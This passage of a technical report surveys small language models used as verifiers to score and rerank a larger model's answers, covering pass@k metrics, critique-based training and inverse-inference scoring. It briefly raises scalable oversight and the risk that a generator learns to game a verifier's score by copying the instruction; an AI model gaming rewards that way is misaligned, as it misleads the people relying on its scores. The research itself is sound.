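# Using a small language model's reasoning to score and rerank a larger model's answers

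## How a small model can grade a larger one

Reranking is a way to get better answers from a large language model without retraining it. The model answers the same question several times, a second model scores each answer, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. In one version, the second model is much smaller than the first and reasons in writing about each answer before scoring it.

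Researchers use several overlapping vocabularies for this, so this report uses the following terms. The *generator* is the model whose answers are being judged (people who go on to train it also call it the policy). Its N answers to one question make up the *pool*. The *verifier* is the model that judges them. It is given the question and the answer, but not the correct solution. Its text ends in a *verdict*, such as Yes or No, and the system turns one or more verdicts into a *score*. *Best-of-N* means sampling N answers and returning the one with the highest score.

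### One question, five answers

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the whole procedure with a school-mathematics question. Tim replaces a $60 cable package with streaming services. Netflix costs $10 a month. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost $10 each, but he gets 20% off both for bundling them. How much does he save? The bundle costs $16, so he pays $26 in total and saves $34.

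Suppose a generator samples five answers and a verifier grades each one. The answers and scores are made up for illustration, but the mistake that leads to $42 comes from the paper.

| Answer | Saving | Working | Verdict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $42 | Charges $10 for the pair, overlooking "each" | No | 0.04 |
| 2 | $42 | Same slip | Yes | 0.61 |
| 3 | $34 | Correct | Yes | 0.93 |
| 4 | $36 | Takes 20% off Netflix too | No | 0.10 |
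| 5 | $42 | Same slip | No | 0.08 |

The system returns answer 3. Without a verifier, the usual fallback is a *majority vote*, also known as self-consistency, which returns the most common final answer in the pool, here $42. Voting needs no model calls beyond the sampling, but it fails whenever a particular wrong answer appears more often than the right one.

Answers 1, 2 and 5 contain the same mistake but get different scores. This happens with real verifiers too, because their written reasoning can differ from run to run. In the paper's actual case, a verifier that wrote out its reasoning caught the missing "each" and gave the $42 answer a score of 0.0015, while one that wrote no reasoning gave it 0.999. This is a single example that illustrates the method's strengths, so it is weak evidence of how often writing out the reasoning works better.

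### Kinds of verifier

A *chain of thought* is the series of intermediate reasoning steps a model writes before its conclusion. A generator writes one when it solves a problem, and a verifier can write one when it checks the answer.

A *reward model* is anything that takes a question and an answer and returns a signal of the answer's quality. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, notes that researchers also call it a verifier or an evaluator, depending on the context. The term "reward model" comes from reinforcement learning, where the signal is the reward that a model is trained to increase.

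A *discriminative verifier* is a language model trained on answers labelled right or wrong. It outputs a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that an answer is correct. A *generative verifier* writes a critique of the answer, then a verdict. The simplest score is the probability that the model assigns to the word "Yes" as its verdict. Because the critique is sampled, the system can also spend more computation on a hard judgement by averaging the scores from several critiques of the same answer, which a discriminative verifier cannot do.

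Verifiers also differ in how much of an answer each score covers. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) distinguish outcome reward models, which give one score to a complete response, from process reward models, which score every reasoning step. Step scores show where a solution goes wrong, and the survey's authors find them often better for choosing among multi-step solutions when reliable step labels exist, though those labels are expensive. A generative verifier's critique may go through an answer line by line, but if it ends in one verdict on the whole answer, it is still an outcome judgement, which is the usual case in reranking.

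The approach took its present shape in 2021, when Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school-mathematics problems, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, and trained discriminative verifiers to pick the best of 100 sampled solutions. This helped about as much as making the generator 30 times larger. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues trained verifiers to write critiques, and one with 9 billion parameters raised the share of GSM8K problems that Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro solved from 73% to 93.4%. In 2025 researchers began using reasoning models, which already write a long chain of thought before answering, as verifiers. In *When Reasoning Beats Scale*, Anjum (2025) had a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model choose among candidate database queries. Of the queries it chose, 56% ran correctly, compared with 54% for an older 13-billion-parameter model without such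 reasoning. The difference is only eight of 400 questions, so the result is interesting mainly because the small model did about as well as the much larger one.

### What reranking can and cannot raise

*Pass@1* is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. In the pool above it is one in five. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, and estimating it takes a little care. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave what is now the standard estimator. Sample n answers to each question, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and average this quantity over all questions:

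$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of k answers that contain no correct answer. If one of five answers is correct, six of the ten possible pairs leave it out, so pass@2 is 1 − 6/10, or 0.4.

With an observed pass@1 of 0.2, computing pass@2 as 1 − (1 − 0.2)² = 0.36 gives an estimate that is too low on average, because the formula allows the same answer to be drawn twice. Chen and colleagues drew 200 answers per question to estimate pass@k for k up to 100, because an estimate from only k answers is very noisy.

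*Selected accuracy* is the share of questions the system gets right after the verifier picks one answer from each pool. It can never exceed pass@N, because the verifier can only pick a correct answer if the pool contains one. Chen and colleagues similarly describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that knows the tests in advance pick the best of k samples. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) defines the generation-verification gap as pass@N minus selected accuracy.

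A claim that a verifier "improved pass@k" needs careful reading, because reordering a fixed pool of N answers doesn't change pass@N. A verifier can improve the pass@k of a shortlist made up of the k highest-scoring answers. In the example, the two highest-scoring answers (3 and 2) include the right one, whereas two drawn at random would include it 40% of the time. This helps when a person or a test suite will check several candidates, because the verifier doesn't have to rank the right answer first. The advantage shrinks as k approaches N and disappears when k equals N. Raising pass@N requires a different pool, produced by more sampling or a changed generator.

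Raw selected accuracy is hard to compare across generators, since some pools leave far more room for improvement than others. A better measure is the *share of headroom recovered*:

$$\text{headroom recovered} = \frac{\text{selected accuracy} - \text{pass@1}}{\text{pass@}N - \text{pass@1}}$$

A random pick scores 0 on average and a perfect verifier scores 1. A negative value means the verifier does worse than chance. The measure is undefined when pass@1 equals pass@N, because no verifier can then do better than a random pick.

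Chen and colleagues' Codex-S model solved 37.7% of its programming problems with one sample per problem. With 100 samples, at least one was correct for 77.5% of the problems. Choosing the sample to which Codex-S itself gave the highest average log-probability per token solved 44.5%. This gained 6.8 of the 39.8 percentage points that perfect selection would have gained, or about 17%. The rule uses no verifier, and a trained verifier ought to gain more.

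How much a judge appears to help depends heavily on the baseline. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same formula on pools of ten answers, but replaces pass@1 with the accuracy of greedy decoding, where the generator always takes its most probable next token. Greedy answers tend to be better than random samples, so a random pick scores −0.193. The best of the paper's ten judges, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.177, and the judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between −0.149 and 0.039. The small judges would look much better against a random pick, but they add almost nothing for someone who can get the generator's greedy answer.

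Some systems keep sampling answers until the verifier accepts one, instead of ranking a pool. How well this works depends on the verifier's *true positive rate*, the share of correct answers it accepts, and its *true negative rate*, the share of wrong answers it rejects. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines *verifier gain* as the accuracy among accepted answers minus the generator's own accuracy. If a verifier with a true positive rate of 90% and a true negative rate of 60% checks 100 answers, half of them correct, it accepts 45 correct answers and 20 wrong ones. About 69% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 19 points. If the true negative rate falls to 10%, the verifier still accepts 45 correct answers but also accepts 45 wrong ones, so the gain is zero.

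### Why the verifier is small

Using a small model as the verifier saves computation. A verifier must read every answer in the pool, and a generative one must also write a critique of each, so checking can easily take more computation than answering. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that beating a majority vote can take 10 to 128 times the computation per question. The computation per token grows roughly with the number of parameters a model uses, so a 3-billion-parameter verifier can write more than twenty tokens with the computation a 70-billion-parameter model needs for one. Saad-Falcon and colleagues combined many verifiers of up to about 70 billion parameters, then trained a single 400-million-parameter model to reproduce the combined scores. It kept 98.7% of the full system's accuracy and cut the computation for verification by up to 99.97%. This is evidence that a small model can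 score answers with little computation once larger models have supplied scores to learn from, but the model writes no reasoning, so it isn't evidence that a small model's reasoning can produce those scores.

The other reason comes from AI safety. As models become more capable than the people and systems that supervise them, those supervisors have to judge work they could not have produced. *Confirmation bias* (2025) defines research on *scalable oversight* as the search for protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. Pairing a small verifier with a large generator is a convenient way to study this problem experimentally, because researchers can use questions with known answers and count the verifier's mistakes.

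In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) describe one such pair, in which Gemini 3 Flash labeled Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to a set of abstract grid puzzles. Flash solved 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, and Pro solved 62.5%. They point out that when the labels are used as a training reward, accepting a wrong answer does more damage than rejecting a correct one. Accepting a wrong answer reinforces the generator's flawed reasoning, whereas rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward the generator had earned.

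A weak model may be more useful as a critic than as a grader. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model criticises a stronger model's answer, which the stronger model then revises. The stronger model improved, and the paper presents critiquing as easier for a weak model than labelling or judging. The stronger model can also ignore a bad objection, whereas a reranker has to use the scores it is given.

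### Is checking easier than solving?

Using a small model to grade a larger one depends on the small model being able to judge answers that it could not reliably have found. The case for this starts with familiar tasks whose answers are easier to check than to find. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of sudoku, where solving a puzzle means trying many candidates against the constraints, while checking a completed grid is trivial.

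A solver has to search for a chain of deductions that leads from the question to the answer, while a checker only has to test whether a given chain holds (*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, 2026). *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues that anyone with a verifier in effect has a generator too, because they can propose candidates and test each one until something passes. The gap between the two abilities is then the amount of search required, and whether such search can be avoided in general is the P versus NP question. The same paper cautions that when the verifier judges quality only approximately, selection raises the expected quality of the output but guarantees nothing.

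Many tasks lack this asymmetry. Wei's counterexamples include adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking takes about as much work as solving, and fact-checking an essay, which can take longer than writing it. Wei also notes that a competition mathematics answer is trivial to check with an answer key, but a verifier in a reranking system has no key. Given only "$42", it would have to solve Tim's problem from scratch. Its advantage comes from seeing the generator's working, which lets it look for a false step instead. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces the idea of a gap between solving and checking partly to psychology, where recognising something is easier than recalling it. It also cites one evaluation that found no gap on a benchmark of factual questions, but doesn't take this as proof that factual tasks lack one.

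However, a model that can't solve a problem may not understand it well enough to see what is wrong with another model's attempt. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, cite earlier work by Krumdick and colleagues in which a judge's performance varied significantly with whether it could answer the question itself. Lu and colleagues likewise found, across 21 models, that accuracy at verifying tends to rise with accuracy at solving.

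A more radical version holds that, unlike people, language models may find it harder to judge answers than to produce them. Training rewards them for producing expert-looking text, so they could become better at producing it than at assessing it. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) tested this on 13 language datasets. On ten of them, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 did better than people at producing answers but worse at picking the right answer from a list. Performance at picking depended heavily on the wrong options. On one summarisation task, GPT-4 chose correctly every time when the alternatives were plainly off-topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. Those models are now several generations old, so the percentages probably don't apply to current ones. The mechanism is still a concern, because a strong generator's mistakes are likely to be subtle.

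Both sides can be right, because a small model can fail at a problem for different reasons. If it can't find a method, a finished solution supplies one, and the model may be able to check it easily. But if it lacks a fact, or misreads "each" in the same way the generator did, it will probably approve the mistake. Overall solving accuracy doesn't distinguish between these cases.

Small verifiers may also help without checking solutions in the ordinary sense. Cobbe and colleagues found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and they suggested that the verifier may often rely on fairly coarse heuristics to tell one generator's good solutions from its bad ones. Such heuristics could raise the accuracy of the selected answers, but they would help little once the generator's wrong solutions looked like its correct ones.

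## Training a small verifier to write critiques

A verifier that must write out its reasons before giving a verdict has less room to rely on coarse heuristics, but the good critiques it needs for training are scarce. Mathematics datasets come with answer keys, so a program can easily label a solution right or wrong, but they rarely include explanations of what is wrong with a particular failed attempt. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang and colleagues used a language model to write the explanations. Much of the later work copies their method, GenRM (short for generative reward model), or changes one part of it.

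*AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025) mentions two similar approaches from 2024. Mahan and colleagues also used the probability of words such as "Yes" and "No" as the score, and Ankner and colleagues had a model reason about a response before scoring it.

### The recipe

The first step is to collect correct and incorrect solutions. For GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues sampled 50 solutions to each of about 7,200 training problems and kept at most 16 correct and 16 incorrect ones per problem. They trained on equal numbers of each. Without this balance, a verifier could have done fairly well in training by approving everything, since the generator, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, gets about 73% of such problems right.

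Gemini 1.0 Pro also wrote the critiques of these solutions, using a prompt that cast it as a mathematics teacher. The prompt contained the question, the solution, and a reference solution under the heading "Expected Answer", with an instruction to use the reference to find any wrong step. Any sampled solution that had reached the right final answer could serve as the reference, so nobody had to write one by hand.

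Zhang and colleagues then discarded every critique whose verdict disagreed with the answer key. Critiques that miss the real flaw can still pass this filter, because a critic with only two possible verdicts will often guess the right one. Suppose a critic finds the real flaw in 60 of 100 wrong solutions and guesses on the other 40. About 20 of those guesses will be No, the correct verdict, so the filter keeps 80 critiques, a quarter of which are lucky guesses. Showing the critic a reference solution reduces the guessing.

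The labels can also be wrong. An automatic checker sometimes rejects a correct answer, and a solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. To limit these errors, Zhang and colleagues used a solution's critiques only if more than half agreed with the checker.

The small model is then trained on the remaining critiques. Its input is the question, the solution and the phrase "Let's verify step by step." Its target output is the critique, the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and the verdict. The input leaves out the reference solution because the verifier won't have one when it grades new answers.

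Finally, the training data includes some correct solutions for the model to imitate, so that it practises solving as well as grading. Both tasks use the ordinary loss for fine-tuning a language model, which penalises the model for assigning a low probability to each next token of the target text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta, \mathcal{D}) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

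Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for the input and y for the target text. The combined loss adds the two tasks together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GenRM}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta, \mathcal{D}_{\text{verify}}) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta, \mathcal{D}_{\text{correct}})$$

The mixing weight λ sets how much solving counts relative to grading. At zero, the model learns only to grade. At 1/4, the value Zhang and colleagues used for GSM8K, the effect is like training on one solution for every four critiques. Some practice at solving improved grading on every task they tried, which fits the finding that models better at solving tend to be better at verifying. Too much made grading worse. Learning to critique also made the model a better solver, but that is of little use in reranking, where a larger model produces the answers.

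With this loss, nearly all of the training goes into imitating the teacher's prose rather than getting the verdict right, because the verdict is a single token at the end of a long critique.

### The cable bill, step by step

A verifier trained this way critiqued the wrong solution to the streaming question from the previous section. The solution counts $8 for Hulu and Disney Plus together instead of $8 each. The verifier marked the first two steps, $60 for cable and $10 for Netflix, as correct. It marked the $8 as incorrect, worked out the right price of $16 and used it to calculate the correct saving. It then marked the remaining steps as incorrect and ended with "No". The score of 0.0015 mentioned earlier is the average probability of "Yes" over 32 such critiques.

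The critique puts its corrected figures under the heading "Expected Answer", which introduced the reference solution in the teacher's prompt. The verifier isn't given a reference solution, so it has learned to write its own. Part of its checking therefore consists of solving the problem again and comparing the results.

Another of the paper's examples shows this more clearly. In the question, John is 28 and was twice Jim's age when Digimon came out 20 years ago. A solution sets up the wrong equation and concludes that Jim is 44. The verifier marks that equation as correct, then solves the problem itself (John was 8, so Jim was 4 and is now 24) and rejects the solution because the answers differ. The verdict is right, but the critique places the error in the wrong step. In a third example, about scoops of ice cream, the critique calculates that the customer gets six scoops, states in the next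 line that the answer is four, and still correctly rejects the proposed answer of three.

For reranking, a right verdict with a muddled explanation is good enough. But a verifier that works by solving the problem again will be less reliable on problems it can't solve. In one example that hints at this, a verifier trained only on school mathematics graded an answer to a competition problem about the equation of a line. Its critique found the algebra slip, but the average score across 32 critiques was 0.438, a fairly high probability of being correct for a wrong answer. These examples were chosen to illustrate the method, so they show how the verifier can succeed or fail but not how often.

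### What the trained verifiers achieved

Zhang and colleagues trained Google's open Gemma models with 2, 7 and 9 billion parameters to judge mathematics solutions from Gemini 1.0 Pro. The researchers describe Gemini 1.0 Pro as more capable than the Gemma models, and it is very probably larger, but Google hasn't disclosed its size. All these models are several generations old, so the comparisons between verifiers are more useful than the absolute percentages.

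On GSM8K, the 9-billion-parameter verifier raised accuracy from 73% to 93.4% by choosing among 16 solutions per problem. On MATH500, a set of 500 much harder competition problems, it raised accuracy from 28% to 44.6% by choosing among 32 solutions, although it had been trained only on school mathematics. With about five solutions per MATH500 problem, it matched a discriminative verifier that had 32.

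Both starting figures are for a single sampled answer, which makes any selection method look better by comparison. The verifier also beat majority voting, a harder baseline, on MATH500. A comparison with discriminative verifiers is more informative still, because it separates the benefit of writing critiques from the benefit of having a trained verifier at all. The table gives Zhang and colleagues' results on four mathematics subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, again after training only on school mathematics.

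| Subject | One sampled answer | Discriminative verifier | Critique-writing verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

Most of the improvement comes from using a trained verifier, whether or not it writes critiques. On high-school mathematics, the discriminative verifier adds 22.6 points and the critiques add another 1.3. The critiques help more on harder subjects such as college mathematics, where they account for 3.1 of the 8.5 points gained.

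The critique-writing verifier also had the advantage of more computation, since it wrote 32 critiques of every answer, or 1,024 for the 32 answers to one question. On college mathematics, however, a single critique per answer was enough to beat the discriminative verifier. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version that answered Yes or No without writing a critique, and it did about as well as a discriminative verifier or slightly better. So most of the improvement came from the written reasoning rather than from expressing the score as a word.

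Training also mattered a great deal. All three Gemma verifiers graded GSM8K solutions better than Gemini 1.0 Pro did when it was only prompted to grade them, even though it wrote the same number of critiques. This is the study's best evidence for using a small verifier. The Gemma models were trained on Gemini's own critiques, but Gemini wrote those with access to a reference solution, which it didn't have in this comparison.

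The largest gain in the paper, from 5% to 45.3%, comes from two string-manipulation tasks, sorting words and joining their last letters. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was both the generator and the starting point for the verifier, so the result doesn't show whether a small model can judge a larger one. Because a program wrote the training critiques, they contained no errors, and the trained verifier came close to perfect selection. This suggests how well the method can work when the critiques are flawless and the task breaks down into trivial checks.

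### What improved the verifier

On MATH500, accuracy rose with size for both generative and discriminative verifiers, and the generative ones were more accurate at all three sizes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models benefit more from written reasoning because they generate better text in general. If so, a very small verifier loses some of the benefit that justifies having it write critiques.

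Critiques written with a reference solution produced a clearly better verifier than critiques written without one. The verifier also improved when it was trained on several critiques of each solution instead of one, and when the number of solutions per problem increased from 8 to 32. The researchers suspect that individual critiques contain errors, and that training on several critiques of the same solution keeps the model from learning any one critique's mistakes.

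Later work supports that suspicion. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, used nearly the same method, with a 7-billion-parameter model writing the critiques. In samples of 30 critiques that had passed the verdict filter, they judged 77% to 80% sound. Samples this small could easily be off by ten percentage points, but a filter that checks only the verdict evidently lets through a fair number of bad explanations.

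### Whether the critic should see the answer

Reference-guided critiques also have a weakness, because a critic given the answer can reach the right verdict without examining the reasoning. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in training a 27-billion-parameter general-purpose verifier. Critiques written with a hint stating which response was best sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. Training on a mixture of hinted and unhinted critiques gave an average score of 68.8 across several benchmarks. Removing the hinted critiques lowered it to 68.0, and removing the unhinted ones lowered it to 67.4. The differences are small, but the unhinted critiques seem to have been more useful.

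In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) removed the need for the reference. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote 16 critiques of each solution without knowing the answer. For each step in the solution, the researchers took the majority judgement, correct or incorrect. They then picked one critique per solution that agreed with the majority at every step, and trained a 14-billion-parameter verifier on these critiques. They tested whether the verifier could find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there was none, using a score that comb​ines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions.

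| Training critiques | Verifier that explains each step | Verifier that only labels each step |
|---|---|---|
| One critique, no reference | 59.8 | 63.9 |
| Reference-guided | 63.2 | 66.4 |
| Chosen by step-by-step vote, no reference | 65.7 | 67.5 |

The middle row confirms that a reference helps, as Zhang and colleagues had found, but voting helped more. Rahman and colleagues explain that a critic given the answer judges each step by how the solution ends, so it approves flawed steps when the final answer is right and rejects sound ones when the final answer is wrong. Their critic had only a correct answer, while Zhang and colleagues' critic had a full worked solution, which gives more to compare each step with. The comparison may therefore be a little unfair to the original recipe. It also tests whether a verifier can locate an error, which a reranker doesn't need to do.

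In the right-hand column, the verifiers that only labelled the steps scored higher in every row, which counts against the idea that writing helps. But when Rahman and colleagues used their best verifiers to supply rewards for training another model, the verifier that wrote explanations gave the better result, with an average accuracy of 47.4% against 44.1%. How much the explanations help therefore seems to depend on what the verifier is used for.

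### Rewarding the verdict

Another way around bad critiques is to train the verifier with reinforcement learning instead of imitation. Zhang and colleagues suggested this as a next step, and several groups have since tried it. The verifier writes its own critique of a solution, a program compares the verdict with the known label, and training makes critiques that led to a correct verdict more likely. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) uses this scheme, which needs labelled solutions but no example critiques. The training signal now depends entirely on the verdict, which had little weight in the original loss.

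This reward does not check the critique directly. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the critique should improve anyway, because when the right verdict depends on following the steps, rewarding right verdicts favours critiques that follow them. But a verifier can also get the verdict right without following the steps, by guessing or by solving the problem again.

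Yang and colleagues measured how much reinforcement learning adds after a verifier has learned to imitate critiques. Their generator and verifier were the same size, and the verifier's scores weighted a vote among 16 answers. With 1.5-billion-parameter models, a plain majority vote scored 55.7% across five mathematics benchmarks. Weighting the vote with a verifier that had only learned to imitate critiques gave 55.5%, and reinforcement learning raised this to 58.2%. With 7-billion-parameter models, the three figures were 61.8%, 62.2% and 63.0%.

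Imitation looks much less effective here than in the GSM8K result, although the two studies differ in critic quality, problem difficulty and baseline. This is a good reason for anyone training a verifier of one or two billion parameters to go beyond imitation.

Imitation may still be a necessary first stage. Before it, Yang and colleagues' base models could hardly write critiques and often just repeated the prompt or the solution. But Liu and colleagues started from a model that could already follow instructions, and reinforcement learning improved it from 66.1 to 68.7 even without critiques to imitate first.

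Rewarding a verifier for its verdicts can teach it to give every answer the same score, which makes it useless for reranking. When Yang and colleagues trained on data with more wrong solutions than right ones, the verifier learned to reject everything, so they had to rebalance the data for this stage. *$V_1$* (2026) describes a similar collapse in a model that scored pairs of programs. Without a threshold in the reward, the model learned to give every program a safe, middling score such as 0.5.

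In *$V_1$*, learning to compare solutions also made the model better at writing them, which supports the other half of the original recipe. *Putting the Value Back in RL* (2025) likewise trains one model to solve and verify together. Its 7-billion-parameter model became far more accurate at verifying than a similar model that was only prompted to verify, but it gave its verdicts without writing critiques.

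### How well the original findings have held up

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), two of whom had worked on the original study, repeated the method with newer models in *When To Solve, When To Verify*. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, wrote critiques given the correct solution, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on those with correct verdicts. The trained verifier needed as little as a sixteenth of the computation to match an untrained one. Although trained on easier problems, it also reached nearly twice the accuracy of a majority vote on a 2024 competition set, but used far more computation than the vote. Individual critiques were still noisy, and in most cases the verifier needed at least 32 per answer to do well. The generator and verifier were again the same size.

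Critiques are more likely to beat a plain number when the material is unfamiliar. *GRAM* (2025) compared discriminative and generative verifiers on data about which of two responses people prefer. The discriminative model did better on test data like its training data, and the generative model did better on unfamiliar data. This is consistent with the MMLU results, where critiques helped most on the subjects furthest from school mathematics.

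Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) made the most careful comparison in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, training each kind of verifier from the same starting models. In mathematics, generative verifiers, which write critiques, beat discriminative ones, which don't. Across 14 subjects, including law and health, the most reliable design was the one Zhang and colleagues had used, in which the verifier writes a critique and then gives a single verdict on the whole answer. When the researchers trained on one subject at a time, the discriminative verifiers got much worse and the generative ones only slightly worse, so writing critiques also seems to help verifiers learn from limited data.

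Verifiers that wrote a verdict on every step did poorly outside mathematics, and Lee and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how they filtered the training critiques. They kept a critique only if its verdicts matched the labels at every step up to the first error. Critiques of long solutions rarely passed this filter, so the verifier trained mostly on short solutions and then had to grade long ones. Filtering on the final verdict alone distorted the data much less.

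Another experiment tested whether verifiers use the intermediate steps at all. It took solutions that contain an error but still reach the right answer, and replaced their intermediate steps with steps from other solutions. The verifiers' accuracy fell sharply, whereas it would have changed little if they had only memorised which answers were correct. It fell more for verifiers with 7 billion parameters than for those with 1.5 billion, which suggests that the smaller ones relied less on the reasoning.

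Lee and colleagues' study is also one of the few to include a generator clearly larger than the verifier. Their main verifier had 14 billion parameters, and one of the five generators had 70 billion. They built the verifier from a model that had already learned to reason at length, whereas Zhang and colleagues started from ordinary Gemma models.

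## Starting from a small reasoning model

Since 2025, small reasoning models have been free to download. Someone building a verifier can prompt one as it is, fine-tune it on example critiques, or use reinforcement learning to reward it for correct verdicts. Prompting needs no labelled data or training, so it is the natural first option to try.

### Why prompting often fails

*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 general-purpose models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters on RewardBench 2, where a judge has to pick the best of four responses to an instruction. When the models rated each response separately, they picked the right one 17.3% of the time on average, less than the 25% expected from guessing. The average rose only to 19.7% when they saw two responses at a time, and to 21.0% when they saw all four together.

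Part of the shortfall comes from the scoring. Wang and colleagues counted ties as wrong answers, along with any output they could not extract a rating from. About a fifth of the attempts to rate answers directly produced no usable rating, and on the rest the models averaged 26.6%, which is roughly chance.

Ties probably lowered even the 17.3% figure. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model gave a usable result 98% of the time but was right in only 8.5% of those cases, whereas a model that rated at random and never tied would be right 25% of the time. A reranker can break ties at random, so ties would not make it worse than guessing. The low figure is therefore a sign that the ratings contain very little information, rather than that they are systematically wrong. The test also capped every output at 512 tokens, a few hundred words, which left little room for reasoning.

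Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, allowed reasoning models much longer outputs and still found prompting unreliable. They prompted four models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters to judge whether solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems were correct. The smallest gave no usable verdict on more than half of the solutions. Some outputs solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution, and others looped until they reached the token limit. The wording of the prompt also mattered. With three different prompts, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 40.1, 50.6 and 65.4 out of 100 on the same set of solutions.

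### Inferring the question from the answer

Wang and colleagues propose a way to use a small model without asking it for a verdict. The verifier sees only the response and infers the instruction that most plausibly produced it. A program then compares the inferred instruction with the real one. The method, which they call FLIP, uses the overlap in words as the score:

$$r(x, y) = F_1(x, x') = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

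Here x is the real instruction and x′ is the one inferred from the response y. P is the share of words in x′ that also appear in x, and R is the share of words in x that also appear in x′.

In one example, the instruction asked for 20 animated films from the 1990s. Given a correct list, the verifier inferred a request for popular animated films from the 1990s, which scored 0.381. Given a list that included several films from the 2000s, it inferred a request for films released between 1991 and 2005, which scored 0.186. The wrong dates changed the inferred request, so the verifier didn't have to detect the error directly.

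Wang and colleagues suggest that this works because small models are better at producing plausible text than at judging it. Across the 13 models, FLIP picked the best response 34.5% of the time, but its advantage varied greatly by task. The table compares FLIP with whichever of the three direct methods did best.

| Task | Best direct method, all outputs | FLIP, all outputs | Best direct method, usable outputs | FLIP, usable outputs |
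|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on topic | 27.3% | 59.6% | 40.8% | 61.3% |
| Factual accuracy | 20.0% | 27.9% | 29.7% | 30.7% |
| Following precise instructions | 18.0% | 23.3% | 29.5% | 29.0% |
| Mathematics | 21.2% | 27.2% | 37.6% | 39.8% |

When unusable outputs are excluded, FLIP has a large advantage only in spotting responses that wander off topic. The comparison is slightly unfair to FLIP, because the direct methods that rank responses against each other see more than one response and also leave out more of the test. Wrong answers to open-ended requests often look like good answers to other requests, but in mathematics they usually look like answers to the same problem, which is why mathematics benefits so little. Someone reading a solution to the cable-bill problem could reconstruct the question equally well whether it ended in $34 or $42.

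FLIP also helped with reranking. An 8-billion-parameter generator wrote 16 responses to each instruction, and verifiers with 1 to 8 billion parameters chose among them, so only some of the verifiers were much smaller than the generator. Accuracy rose from 54.0% to 62.5% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and from 23.7% to 27.1% on competition mathematics. Wang and colleagues did not compare this with a majority vote, which is easy to take on mathematics problems. To check that the gains came from the inference step, they also scored each response directly by its word overlap with the instruction, which lowered IFEval accuracy to 52.3%.

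In the training experiment, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model learned from the scores of smaller verifiers, with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. Its average on five benchmarks started at 62.3%. With the smaller verifier, it rose to 63.5% using direct ratings and 64.6% using FLIP. With the larger verifier, it rose to 64.1% and 64.9%. FLIP added about one point more than direct ratings. Direct ratings helped more here than the RewardBench result would suggest, perhaps because the verifiers could use far more than 512 tokens.

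A generator trained this way could learn to earn a high score by repeating the instruction in its response. Wang and colleagues found no sign of this. The share of responses that copied the whole prompt fell from 5.3% to 2.3% during training.

FLIP is mainly useful when no suitable trained scorer exists. Skywork-Reward-V2, a discriminative model with only 0.6 billion parameters trained on 26 million comparisons between responses, scored 79.5% on staying on topic and 71.6% on mathematics, under slightly more lenient scoring. Wang and colleagues recommend using such a model where one fits the task. FLIP also loses its advantage as models grow. Among models with 12 to 32 billion parameters, comparing responses in pairs scored 36.1% on mathematics, while FLIP scored 26.3%.

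### Fine-tuning on a thousand critiques

For mathematics, fine-tuning is a more promising fix, and Khalifa and colleagues showed that it takes surprisingly little data. Their verifier, ThinkPRM, checks a solution step by step and then judges it as a whole.

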